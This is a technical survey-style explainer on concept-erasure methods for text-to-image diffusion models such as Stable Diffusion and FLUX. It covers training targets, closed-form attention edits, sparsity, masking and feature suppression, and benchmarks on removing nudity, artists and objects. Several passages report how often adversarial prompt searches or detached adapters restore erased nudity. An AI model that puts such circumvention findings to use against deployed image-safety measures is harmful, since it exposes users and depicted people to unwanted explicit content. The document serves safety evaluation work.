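In each update, the model under training draws a picture from the concept's name and stops partway. A frozen copy of the original, the teacher, predicts the noise in the half-finished picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt. The program combines the two predictions into the target and adjusts the new model's weights to reduce

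loss = ‖e_new(c) − target‖²

Suppose the teacher predicts 0.20 for one cell without the prompt and 0.50 with it. The prompt shifts the prediction by 0.30, so at n = 1 the target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. Guidance magnifies this change. At a scale of 7.5, the original model's guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45. If the new model still predicts 0.20 without the prompt, its guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.30) = −2.05. The prompt's effect is as large as before, but it now steers away from the concept. In practice, the prediction without the prompt may drift because nothing in the loss keeps it fixed.

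The derivation covers everything the model draws, but the loss measures only its response to one name, so experiments are needed to show whether the effect extends to other prompts. Gandikota and colleagues trained five models to avoid five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then prompted each with the tower's usual name. The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the five retrained models drew it in 38 on average. Erasure therefore carries over to different wording, but in this test it removed only about half of the towers.

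A larger n suppresses more of the prohibited content but also does more damage to harmless images. The figures below come from models that Gandikota and colleagues trained to avoid nudity. The last column shows how much a classifier's accuracy fell on images of ten harmless object classes.

| Strength n | Nudity removed | Fall in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

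Raising n from 1 to 10 cuts the remaining nudity from 17% of the original amount to 8%. By the calculation used earlier for I2P prompts, a user would then need about 220 images instead of 104 for a 95% chance of one detection. The increase also means that the model often fails to draw a recognisable golf ball or parachute.

### What the model should predict instead

ESD trains the model to move away from a concept but doesn't specify what to generate instead. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "church", the model sometimes removed only the crosses, and a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of images, down from 74% before the erasure.

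Other methods name a replacement for the unwanted concept. Concept ablation, also from 2023, trains the model to treat the concept like a neutral one. Suppose the neutral prediction in the example above is 0.20, the same as with an empty prompt. After full training, the guided value is also 0.20, and the word has no effect. This target leaves less margin for incomplete training than ESD's. If training covers only half the distance from 0.50 to the target, ESD's prediction reaches 0.20, which is enough to cancel the word's effect. With the neutral target, the prediction falls only to 0.35, and the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.15, or about 1.3.

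Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested whether a single neutral target works for every concept. They erased 25 kinds of object one at a time, from five groups such as dogs and vehicles, and generated 500 images of each kind to see which others got worse. Erasing an object mostly damaged images of closely related objects. Images of two unrelated objects, the bell cote and the oboe, got worse whatever the researchers erased, and the original model had already drawn both poorly.

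They also tested different replacements. Redirecting a concept to a synonym did little harm to other concepts but erased the target least. Redirecting it to an unrelated object harmed other concepts about as much as redirecting it to an empty prompt. The best replacement was a close relative that isn't a synonym, such as one breed of spaniel for another, presumably because the weights need to change less.

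Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for such a relative automatically. With t as the replacement and λ as a weighting factor, it solves

min over the new weights, max over t: ‖e_new(c) − e_old(t)‖² + λ · ‖e_new(t) − e_old(t)‖²

The program alternates between searching for the replacement, t, and adjusting the weights. The search for t favours high values of both terms. A high first term rules out synonyms of c, since their predictions would be close to those for c. A high second term favours concepts that the retraining has disturbed, which are usually related to c. When the program adjusts the weights, lowering the first term redirects c to t, and lowering the second protects t. The replacement can be a blend of several vocabulary entries. For nudity, the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

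Bui and colleagues compared several methods on the 4,703 I2P prompts, counting an image if NudeNet found any exposed body part with a confidence above the threshold. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, introduced one of the methods in the table. That method keeps the neutral target but also searches for and protects the concept that erasure disturbs most. The last column applies the earlier formula to the rates at threshold 0.5.

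| Method | Target | Exposure rate, threshold 0.3 | Exposure rate, threshold 0.5 | FID | Images for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | Neutral concept | 13.84% | 9.27% | 20.76 | 31 |
| ESD | Negative direction | 5.32% | 2.36% | 17.14 | 126 |
| Adversarial preservation | Neutral concept | 3.64% | 1.70% | 15.52 | 175 |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | Chosen by search | 5.06% | 1.53% | 14.20 | 195 |

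The adaptive method has the lowest exposure rate at the 0.5 threshold, a sixth of concept ablation's. The choice of target can't explain the whole difference, because adversarial preservation uses a neutral target, like concept ablation, and nearly matches the adaptive method. Something else must have made concept ablation less effective, perhaps its training method or settings that were poorly suited to removing nudity.

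The ranking of the leading methods also depends on the threshold. At 0.3, adversarial preservation has the lowest rate, and the adaptive method barely beats ESD. This may be partly because NudeNet counts bare feet as an exposed body part, and the adaptive method left more of them than its rivals. Bui and colleagues consider preserving feet an advantage, which it is for most purposes.

ESD also did worse here than in its own paper, where Gandikota and colleagues found exposed body parts in 2.8% of its images, about half the 5.32% in the table. The two groups probably counted in a similar way, because their rates for the unmodified model were almost the same: 16.7% here, at threshold 0.3, and 16.9% in the ESD paper. Differences of a percentage point or less between methods, such as the one between 2.36% and 1.53%, are therefore smaller than the variation between laboratories.

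### Which weights to change

Retraining only the cross-attention layers makes the erasure depend on the words of the prompt, which works well for an artist's name. Gandikota and colleagues had 13 people rate, from 1 to 5, how likely an image was to be the work of a given artist. The original model's images in an artist's style averaged 3.21, and images from models with the artist erased through cross-attention averaged 1.12. Retraining the other layers to erase Van Gogh also removed features of his style from pictures in other artists' styles.

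Models often generate nudity when the prompt doesn't name it. In those cases, changing how cross-attention handles the word "nudity" may do almost nothing, while changing the other layers can take effect whenever bare skin begins to form.

Gandikota and colleagues tested this retraining on the sexual category of I2P, where NudeNet and Q16 together flagged 35% of the original model's images. Retraining cross-attention at strength n = 3 lowered the share to 23%. Retraining the other layers lowered it to 12% at n = 3, and to 16% even at n = 1. Retraining the other layers to avoid "nudity" at n = 3 also lowered the flagged share in the category of shocking images from 52% to 32%, while retraining cross-attention lowered it only to 46%.

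Bui and colleagues (2024) also retrained the layers outside cross-attention to remove nudity. They argue that a few phrases can describe a cassette player, but people can express nudity in too many indirect ways for a single keyword to cover. However, they took their choice of layers from Gandikota and colleagues' experiment, so their results aren't a second test of that choice.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, dispute that removing nudity requires changing layers outside cross-attention. They suspect that ESD's negative target caused its weak results when only the cross-attention layers were trained. Their method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), changes only those layers, training the model's prediction for the concept towards its prediction for an empty prompt. A second copy of the model, whose weights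 are a running average of the first's, generates the partly denoised images used for training, so the training keeps targeting whatever nudity this copy still draws.

The methods were tested on 5,000 images generated from short prompts that differed only in the name of a country. NudeNet classified each image as safe or unsafe and detected exposed body parts.

| Method | Layers changed | Unsafe | Exposed body parts | FID |
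|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | None | 74.2% | 32.1% | 16.6 |
| ESD, n = 3 | Cross-attention | 14.3% | 3.0% | 18.5 |
| ESD, n = 1 | All others | 11.3% | 2.0% | 17.0 |
| ESD, n = 3 | All others | 4.4% | 0.5% | 18.5 |
| SDD | Cross-attention | 2.8% | 0.6% | 17.4 |
| SDD with human feedback | Cross-attention | 0.3% | 0.3% | 17.0 |

With ESD's target, the choice of layers made a large difference, and the layers Gandikota and colleagues recommend did better. But SDD left fewer unsafe images than any version of ESD while changing only the cross-attention layers, so changing other layers wasn't necessary on this test. The comparison doesn't show that SDD's target was responsible for the better result, because SDD also differs from ESD in how it samples its training images, which denoising steps it concentrates on and how long it trains.

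The test is also easier for cross-attention than I2P would be. Its prompts all share one template, unlike I2P's, so a change that responds to the template's wording affects all 5,000 images. A fair test would train one version of SDD on each set of layers and run both on I2P.

The method in the last row of the table replaces the word "nudity" during training with a single vector that is closer to human judgement. Five people gave 650 answers about whether images from the original model showed nudity. Kim and colleagues trained a scoring model on these answers, used it to pick the images that people would most clearly object to, and derived the vector from those images. The vector also cut the unsafe share for ESD's cross-attention version from 14.3% to 4.2%, although the share showing exposed body parts stayed at about 3%. The drop was mainly in provocative images with little exposed skin.

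A saliency mask avoids choosing between whole types of layer. The program computes how strongly each weight affects the erasure loss, and lets training change only the weights with the largest effect:

w_new = w_old + m · Δw, with m = 1 if |∂loss/∂w| is above a threshold and m = 0 otherwise

A weight that hardly affects how the model draws nudity may still matter for drawing hands or trees, so freezing it should protect other images without weakening the erasure much. SalUn, a general unlearning method from 2024, selects weights in this way. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar ranking with the older rule about layers. For nudity, it excludes cross-attention, ranks the remaining weights by gradient and retrains only the top 10%. For an artist's style or a celebrity's face, it retrains all the attention layers.

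### One word or many

ESD learns from one keyword, although people can ask for the same thing in many ways. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, instead train on a set of prompts that put the concept in different contexts. To erase an actor, they pair "the actor waving" with "a man waving", so that the context is the same on both sides and the training changes only the identity. A language model suggests the contexts, and the researchers keep only prompts from which the original model reliably draws the concept. In their objective, k is the context and a the replacement:

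loss = ‖e_new(k + c) − e_old(k + a)‖²

The researchers added varied prompts to several existing methods, using 20 sets of prompts for each concept. When ten celebrities were erased together with ESD, a vision-language model's resemblance score for them fell from 11.8% with single keywords to 5.5% with varied prompts. The score for 15 other celebrities, whom the model was meant to keep, rose from 31.7% to 46.2%. In a separate test on one actor, some variety worked better than very elaborate scenes, which weakened the erasure, probably because the person became a small part of the prompt.

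To measure nudity, Pham and colleagues counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in images generated from the I2P prompts. ACE is an erasure method from 2025.

| Method | Parts found, one keyword | Parts found, varied prompts | FID, one keyword | FID, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 743 | n/a | 14.04 | n/a |
| ESD | 377 | 212 | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Adversarial preservation | 355 | 172 | 14.71 | 14.21 |
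| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 300 | 244 | 14.41 | 13.82 |
| ACE | 39 | 49 | 14.63 | 16.02 |

Varied prompts reduced nudity detections for the three weaker methods and slightly improved their image quality. ACE started from a much lower count and had ten more detections and a slightly higher FID. Six of those ten detections were of male genitalia, the class in which Gandikota and colleagues found NudeNet unreliable. The increase in nudity may therefore not be real, but detector error does not explain the higher FID.

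The totals also overstate how much nudity the original model produced, because 381 of the 743 body parts counted in its images were armpits, bellies or feet. The count of female breasts, the most common of the other parts, fell from 266 to 128 with ordinary ESD and to 72 with varied prompts, so the improvement extends beyond harmless body parts.

The prompts may not account for all of the improvement. Pham and colleagues retrained cross-attention for nudity, noting that earlier work usually retrained the other layers, and describe all other settings as identical to those of the methods they built on. If those methods kept their usual layers, the comparison changed both the layers and the prompts. If they were also restricted to cross-attention, ESD ran in the form its developers found weaker for nudity, which could explain why it removed only about half the detected parts here but cut the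 number of images with exposed parts by 83% in its own paper. In either case, retraining cross-attention with varied prompts did fairly well on I2P, which adds some support to Kim and colleagues' side of the dispute.

Pham and colleagues also tried prompts that an automatic search had assembled to bring nudity back. The recovery rate was 46% to 54% against adversarial preservation, depending on the version of the test, and 39% to 41% against training with varied prompts. Training on 20 sets of prompts evidently doesn't cover the wording that such a search can find.

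### Training on pairs of pictures

Xiang and colleagues argue that any method that redirects words, however many, can leave the model able to draw the concept. Their method, VisualErase, published in October 2026, uses pictures to define what the model should do. Each training pair has a source image that shows the concept and an edited copy that doesn't. For nudity they used 109 pairs, in which an image-editing model had added clothes to the person and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

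The program adds noise to the source image, but trains the denoiser as if the clean picture underneath were the counterpart. Let z_src and z_ref be the latents of the two images, ε the added noise, and a and b the proportions of picture and noise at a given step. The noisy latent is z = a · z_src + b · ε. A denoiser that predicts noise ê implies a clean latent of (z − b · ê) / a. Setting this equal to z_ref and solving for ê gives the target:

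target = (z − a · z_ref) / b = ε + (a/b) · (z_src − z_ref)

If a cell has the value 1.0 in the source and 0.4 in the counterpart, with a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and ε = 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and the target is (1.1 − 0.32) / 0.6 = 1.3. Ordinary training would use the added noise, 0.5, as the target. The extra 0.8 trains the denoiser to remove part of the naked body as if it were noise. In cells where the two images agree, such as those in the background, the target is the added noise.

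Training applies this target with the source image's caption and again with an empty prompt. The empty prompt most clearly distinguishes VisualErase from ESD, which trains the model only on prompts that name the concept. A further term keeps the new model's predictions on the counterparts close to those of the frozen original, so that it still generates clothed people normally.

The researchers tried seven ways of bringing back erased concepts. Six used alternative prompts or vectors in place of words, and the seventh used no text. With VisualErase, the highest recovery rate was 0.1% for nudity, 8% for one celebrity's face and 0% for Van Gogh's style. After erasure with ESD, Van Gogh's style was recognisable in only 2% of images from ordinary prompts, but the text-free test recovered it in 60% of cases. The same test recovered it in 46% of cases with the strongest competing method, which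 alternates erasure with a search for inputs that restore the concept. VisualErase had an FID of 14.7 after style erasure, compared with 14.0 for the original model.

These results are new and come from the method's own developers. The text-free test comes from the lead author's earlier work, and training with an empty prompt addresses the weakness it measures, so a test designed by another group would be more convincing. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged censored or harmless images, so they instead used a vision-language model that looks for recognisable explicit nudity. The nudity figure is therefore not comparable with the NudeNet rates above.

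Unlike ESD, VisualErase requires pictures of the concept. These are easy to collect for nudity or a painter's style, but a developer can't lawfully collect child sexual abuse material. None of the seven tests changed the weights after erasure, so they don't measure how well the erasure withstands further training by someone who has the weights.

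## Rewriting the attention weights that connect text to image

A developer can also erase a concept without training the model. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the denoiser only through the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which multiply each token's text vector. These matrices contain about 2% of the denoiser's weights. A direct calculation can replace them with matrices that respond to the word "nudity" as the old ones did to an empty prompt. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach, called UCE. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that UCE took 1.2 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 62 minutes for ESD.

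### Solving for the new matrices

The developer chooses a substitute for each unwanted concept and lists other concepts that should stay as they are. Let c be the text vector of an unwanted concept, c* the vector of its substitute, and p the vector of a concept on the list. The new matrix W should turn c into whatever the old matrix made of c*, and p into whatever the old matrix made of p. With many concepts, there may be no matrix that does all of this exactly, so the program minimises the total squared error:

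min over W: Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + λ₁ Σⱼ ‖W pⱼ − W_old pⱼ‖² + λ₂ ‖W − W_old‖²

The first term erases the target concepts, and the second preserves a list of other concepts. The third keeps every weight near its old value, which gives some protection to unlisted concepts. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ set how much preservation counts relative to erasure.

This sum has a single lowest point, where its gradient is zero. Setting the gradient to zero and collecting the terms that contain W gives

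W = W_old · A · B⁻¹

A = Σᵢ cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + λ₁ Σⱼ pⱼ pⱼᵀ + λ₂ I

B = Σᵢ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + λ₁ Σⱼ pⱼ pⱼᵀ + λ₂ I

Here I is the identity matrix, and c cᵀ is the matrix of products of each pair of entries in c. A and B differ only in their first terms. If every concept were its own substitute, A and B would cancel and W would equal W_old.

The program repeats this for each key matrix and each value matrix. If a name has several tokens, it uses the last token's vector. The substitute for nudity is the empty prompt, and the substitute for an artist's name can be the word "art".

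### A worked case in two dimensions

Suppose text vectors had only two numbers and the old matrix were the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The developer wants to send (1, 0) to (0, 1) and preserve (0.6, 0.8). With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, A has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (1.48, 0.64), and B has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The new matrix A · B⁻¹ has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), and maps four vectors as follows.

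| Vector | Status | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Erased | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Preserved | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Near-synonym of the erased concept, not listed | (0.45, 0.95) |
| (0, 1) | Not listed | (0.75, 0.25) |

The edit meets both requirements exactly, but the near-synonym still produces some of the erased concept. The first number of each output measures how much of that concept remains, and for the near-synonym it falls only from 0.8 to 0.45. The last row shows a worse problem, since a prompt for (0, 1), which was unrelated to the erased concept, now mostly produces it. In this case (0, 1) is also the substitute, so a careful developer would have listed it.

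Both side effects come from preserving the vector (0.6, 0.8), which means the edit can act only on each vector's component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). The erased vector has a component of 0.8 and receives the full shift of (−1, 1). The near-synonym has a component of 0.28, so it receives 35% of that shift. The vector (0, 1) has a component of −0.6, so it moves 75% as far as the erased vector, in the opposite direction.

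Raising λ₂ to 0.1 reduces the damage but also weakens the erasure. The vector (0, 1) moves to (0.56, 0.44), and the erased vector moves to (0.13, 0.87), which leaves 13% of the concept in place.

Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so an edit can use far more directions and meet dozens of requirements without such drastic side effects. The leak remains a problem for any wording the developer hasn't listed for erasure.

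### Objects, artists and nudity

UCE works best on objects. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, without listing any concepts to preserve. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images, down from 78.2%, and its accuracy on the other nine kinds stayed at about 80%. With ESD, it recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images on average, and its accuracy on the other kinds was 63.2%. The classifier recognised churches in more than half of the images after ESD had erased them, compared with 8% after UCE.

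Artists' names are harder to separate, and erasing many of them damages unrelated images. Starting from 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues erased some and listed the rest for preservation. After 100 erasures, the FID on everyday captions was 15.1, compared with 14.5 for the original model, and the CLIP score had fallen from 31.3 to 30.1. After 500, the FID was 72.4 and the CLIP score 21.1, so the model had largely stopped following prompts unrelated to art. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good images in general. Another possibility is that mapping 500 similar vectors to the same substitute also changes how the model interprets many ordinary words.

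The results for nudity are weaker. In the UCE paper's test on I2P, UCE cut nudity by 49%, while ESD cut it by 64% when it retrained the layers outside cross-attention. Gong and colleagues counted 71% fewer exposed body parts after UCE. *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) used only the 142 I2P prompts related to nudity and found 41% fewer nude images. The three papers count different things, but a good deal of nudity remained in each test. Retraining cross-attention can miss prompts that lead to nudity without naming it, and UCE probably does too.

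In return, UCE changes other images less than ESD does. LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, averaged 0.12 between the original model's images and UCE's for the same everyday captions, compared with 0.23 for ESD.

### Editing again for what remains

After a UCE edit, the word "nudity" alone produces landscapes and other unrelated pictures. But a different input vector can still make the matrices produce their old output for the word. In the two-dimensional case, the edit only rearranges the plane, so some input still produces each output the old matrix could give. Gong and colleagues calculated such a vector for a UCE-edited model, and the model generated nudity again.

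Their method, RECE, uses these vectors to improve the edit. In each round, the program calculates which vector now represents nudity, redirects it to the empty prompt, and solves for the matrices again. Doing this directly spoiled pictures of unrelated things, so RECE favours short vectors, which barely change the matrices when redirected. After three rounds, the newly calculated vectors no longer produced nudity, and further rounds would only have damaged the model. The whole process takes 3.4 seconds.

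Gong and colleagues used NudeNet, with a threshold of 0.6, to count body parts in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts. The third column of the table leaves out feet, bellies and armpits. FID here compares each model's images with the original model's rather than with photographs, so it measures how much the edit changed ordinary pictures.

| Method | Body parts found | Without feet, bellies and armpits | FID against the original model |
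|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 304 | n/a |
| UCE | 186 | 75 | 1.82 |
| ESD | 121 | 33 | 3.73 |
| Concept ablation | 95 | 30 | 7.87 |
| RECE | 66 | 18 | 2.82 |

RECE left the least nudity and changed ordinary pictures less than ESD or concept ablation did. Because RECE edits only cross-attention, this result is more evidence that nudity can be suppressed without changing other layers.

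The extra rounds removed female nudity more effectively than male nudity. UCE reduced the count of female breasts and genitalia from 204 to 37, and RECE reduced it to 8. The corresponding male count fell from 56 to 27 with UCE and to 10 with RECE. The likely reason is that a vector taken from the word "nudity" mostly represents naked women, as do the vectors that RECE derives from it. When Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from that word alone with the original model, they found 89 female body parts and one male body part.

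They also tried to bring nudity back, using 143 I2P prompts that had produced it in the original model. Two automatic searches with access to the edited model's weights succeeded for about 65% of the prompts against RECE and 80% against UCE. A method without that access succeeded for 13% against RECE and 33% against UCE. Against ESD, all three methods succeeded for between 63% and 70%. RECE is therefore much harder to defeat than ESD without access to the weights, but about as hard with it.

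### Many concepts and protected directions

The breakdown after 500 artists raises the question of how to erase many concepts together. *MACE* (2024) trains a separate adapter for each concept and then combines them. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains a small correction to it:

W + U · V

Each correction is the product of a tall, narrow matrix U and a short, wide matrix V. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a rank-4 correction has 6,144 numbers to train instead of 589,824. If 100 such corrections were added together, each would interfere with the others' concepts. MACE instead solves for a single matrix that reproduces the effect of each correction on its own concept's vectors, much as UCE solves for its substitutes.

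According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once, but training an adapter for each one takes a lot of computation. The concepts can be of different types, such as a celebrity's face and a painter's style, and MACE also works on models that generate a picture in only four steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a related two-stage method, EMCID, that makes more than 1,000 changes at once.

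*SPEED* (2025) limits damage to other concepts by restricting the edit to the null space of the preserved vectors, which contains the directions at right angles to all of them. The edit therefore has no effect on any listed concept. The edit in the two-dimensional case already meets this restriction, since it acts only along (0.8, −0.6). Each additional preserved concept can remove a direction, so a longer list protects more concepts but can leave fewer directions for the erasure.

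Novello and Tonello's tests are consistent with that trade-off. On the 142 nudity prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced nudity in 67% of images before any edit, 48% after SPEED and 39% after UCE. But SPEED changes only the value matrices, which may also explain why it erases less.

### Setting most of the weights to zero

Novello and Tonello argue that direct edits lose strength in larger models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 19 million key and value weights, while its successor SDXL has 340 million, and UCE spreads a small change across all of them. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty to UCE's objective, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights in W:

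UCE objective + λ · Σ |w|

With the penalty, the minimum can't be computed in one step, so SPACE approaches it in up to 1,000 small steps. Each step reduces UCE's error and then moves every weight a fixed amount towards zero, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.05, a weight of 0.40 becomes 0.35 and a weight of 0.03 becomes exactly 0. On SDXL, the full process takes less than two minutes and leaves 80% to 90% of the key and value weights at zero.

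The table gives the share of images in which NudeNet found nudity. The last two columns use prompt sets that other researchers assembled to get past safety measures.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | I2P nudity prompts | First adversarial set | Second adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66.9% | 98.2% | 71.6% |
| SPEED | 47.9% | 54.7% | 57.0% |
| UCE | 39.4% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| RECE | 17.6% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
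| SPACE, medium penalty | 21.1% | 27.7% | 14.1% |
| SPACE, strong penalty | 2.8% | 24.5% | 6.3% |

SPACE with the strong penalty does best on two of the three sets, and RECE does best on the third. The adversarial prompts were designed for the unmodified model, so this test is milder than the searches adapted to each edited model, which defeated RECE about 65% of the time.

On SDXL, Novello and Tonello found nudity in 61 images from the original model, 51 after SPEED, 37 after UCE, 23 after RECE and 16 after SPACE. This only partly supports their claim about larger models. UCE reduced the number of nude images by 39% on SDXL and 41% on the smaller model. The reductions from RECE and SPEED were clearly smaller on SDXL, at 62% instead of 74% for RECE and 16% instead of 28% for SPEED. SPACE also had an advantage on SDXL because it targeted a more specific phrase about women, while UCE still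 targeted the word "nudity" because the other phrase made its results worse.

Setting weights to zero also affects concepts that the model should keep. The penalty shrinks all the weights, not just the ones involved in nudity, so SPACE needs further steps to restore the preserved concepts using the remaining weights. When Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh's style from SDXL, CLIP's recognition of it fell from 100% to 72%, but recognition of Picasso's style, which they had not erased, fell further, to 58%. When they erased Monet's style as well, recognition of Picasso's was 92%, so the damage to other concepts is hard to predict.

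The nudity tests applied several penalties to a modified version of SDXL. As the penalty increased, the number of nude images fell from 48 to 19, compared with 55 for UCE. Over the same range, a measure of change in harmless images rose from 0.004 to 0.011. The improvement seems to come from the zeros. With the penalty switched off, the same 1,000 steps gave results close to UCE's, and giving more weight to UCE's erasure term ruined pictures without removing Van Gogh.

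### Why FLUX needs other methods

Newer image generators such as FLUX, a family of open-weight models from the German company Black Forest Labs, have no separate cross-attention layers. They split the half-finished picture into tokens, join these to the text tokens, and let all of them influence each other in every layer. In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore consider cross-attention edits incompatible with such models.

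UCE's formula works for any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, and FLUX has many of these, but it is difficult to find a fixed vector to put into the formula. In Stable Diffusion, a given prompt supplies the same text vectors to every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. In FLUX, a text token takes in information from the noisy picture in the first layer, and its vector changes again in each later layer, so the vector for "nudity" depends on the layer, the step and the picture. A developer could erase an average vector, but the real vectors would then be near-synonyms of the erased one, and part of the concept would leak, as in the two-dimensional case.

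FLUX also makes a different prediction. It is a flow model, trained on straight-line mixtures of noise and picture:

xₜ = (1 − t) · noise + t · picture

The network predicts the velocity, which is the picture minus the noise. If a cell is 0.5 in the noise and 0.9 in the picture, its velocity is 0.4 everywhere on the line between them. Generation starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity toward a picture in a few steps. Methods that retrain a model's predictions can adapt to this more easily than UCE can, because they only need to replace the noise prediction with a velocity prediction.

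### EraseAnything

EraseAnything, a method designed for such models, makes this replacement. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes it as training LoRA adapters on two objectives at once. One is ESD's target, with velocities in place of noise predictions. The other uses the attention map, a table of how strongly each part of the picture draws on each token. It finds the concept's words in the prompt and penalises any attention to them. Like UCE, EraseAnything weakens the link between a word and the picture, but it does so through training, while UCE calculates the change. The two methods probably share a similar limit, because a paraphrase doesn't contain the concept's words.

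The optimisation has two levels, with one problem solved inside another. Erasure is the inner problem, which leaves the outer level for keeping the rest of the model intact. A later version, *EraseAnything++* (2026), also targets flow transformers.

Novello and Tonello point out that when a developer releases open weights with the correction in a separate adapter file, anyone can detach the adapter. The developer can avoid this by adding the correction to the original matrices before release, so that the public receives only the combined weights.

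### Judging only the finished picture

Zhang and colleagues take a different approach to FLUX. ESD and EraseAnything correct the model's prediction at each step, which can change a picture more than necessary. Minimalist Concept Erasure compares only finished outputs. Let F(x, c) be the output that the model reaches from starting noise x and prompt c after all its steps. The loss is

‖F_new(x, c) − F_old(x, ∅)‖² + β · ‖F_new(x, k) − F_old(x, k)‖²

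where c is a prompt with the unwanted concept and k a harmless one. The first term makes the output for the unwanted prompt resemble what the original model draws from the same noise with no prompt. The second keeps harmless pictures unchanged. Generation in a flow model involves no further randomness, so two runs from the same noise differ only because of the prompt or the weights. Zhang and colleagues derive the first term from the probability that a viewer could infer the concept from the picture. Under some simplifying assumptions, the squared difference sets an upper limit on that quantity, so reducing one holds down the other.

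Training on finished outputs requires tracing each error back through every generation step, which normally means storing all the intermediate calculations. The program instead stores only the result of each step and recalculates the rest when needed. Memory use then stays the same regardless of the number of steps, and a single graphics card can handle the 12-billion-parameter model.

Training determines which neurons to switch off without changing the weights. Each neuron has a mask value that varies between 0 and 1 during training, and the program rounds it to 0 or 1 at the end. Twenty prompts containing the concept were enough. With a single prompt, nudity remained in 41% of test images and the FID rose from 40.4 to 89.3.

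Zhang and colleagues tested the fast version of FLUX, which needs only a few steps to generate an image, and adapted ESD to it themselves. The two rows just before FID use public sets of prompts that other researchers had assembled to make models produce nudity again after it had been suppressed.

| Test | Original FLUX | ESD | Minimalist Concept Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity prompts from a language model | 64% | 22% | 4% |
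| I2P | 30% | 23% | 9% |
| First adversarial set | 47% | 36% | 19% |
| Second adversarial set, three versions | 79–83% | 45–59% | 12–19% |
| FID | 40.4 | 43.2 | 41.3 |

The 4% in the first row probably makes the method look better than it is, because all four sample prompts in the paper ask for clothing or covered genitals. The I2P result is less favorable, with about a third of the original nudity remaining. The adversarial sets were fixed in advance, so they don't show how well the masked model would withstand a search designed to defeat it.

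Results for other concepts varied more. Detection of comic-book heroes such as Superman fell from 100% to 10%, compared with 81% after ESD. Guns, knives and drugs still appeared in 43% of images, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the objects' small size. Detection of art styles fell to 1%, but the original model had drawn them recognisably in only 37% of images, perhaps because its developers had already removed many of the styles.

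The choice of neurons to mask affected the results more than any reported change to the loss. Masking the attention layers left nudity in 34% of images. Masking the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, left it in 58%, and masking the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers, left it in 28%. Masking the feed-forward and normalisation layers together reduced it to 4% and gave the best image quality. Attention was therefore not the best place to intervene in FLUX. Finding out what the masked model still contains would require examining its internal activity.

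## Suppressing internal features and steering the sampling steps

A developer can also intervene while the model generates a picture, without changing the weights. Some methods weaken the internal signals that represent a concept, and others correct the noise predictions or the half-finished picture. A company that runs its own service can adjust or switch off these measures, but anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. Developers have found ways to train some of these measures into the weights.

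### Splitting activations into features

Each layer of the denoiser passes on activations, the numbers it has calculated for every location in the picture. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that output a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each location. A single number is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites each location's vector x as a sum of a few features from a long list:

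z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

Here z has one entry per feature, and TopK sets all but the k largest entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a fixed vector b plus a weighted sum of a few of these directions. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Nobody labels the features, but many match something recognisable. Some that Cywiński and Deja examined were active only where the picture showed a butterfly, whatever the picture's style.

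To find the features for a concept, the program compares pictures with and without it. If m_c(i) is feature i's average activation on pictures with the concept and m_o(i) its average on the others, the feature's score is

score(i) = m_c(i) / Σⱼ m_c(j) − m_o(i) / Σⱼ m_o(j)

A feature that makes up 5% of all activation in pictures of horses and 0.1% in other pictures scores 0.049. Most features score close to zero, and Cywiński and Deja needed an average of only 1.9 features per object. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to test whether a model still contains an erased concept, as in SAE-Audit.

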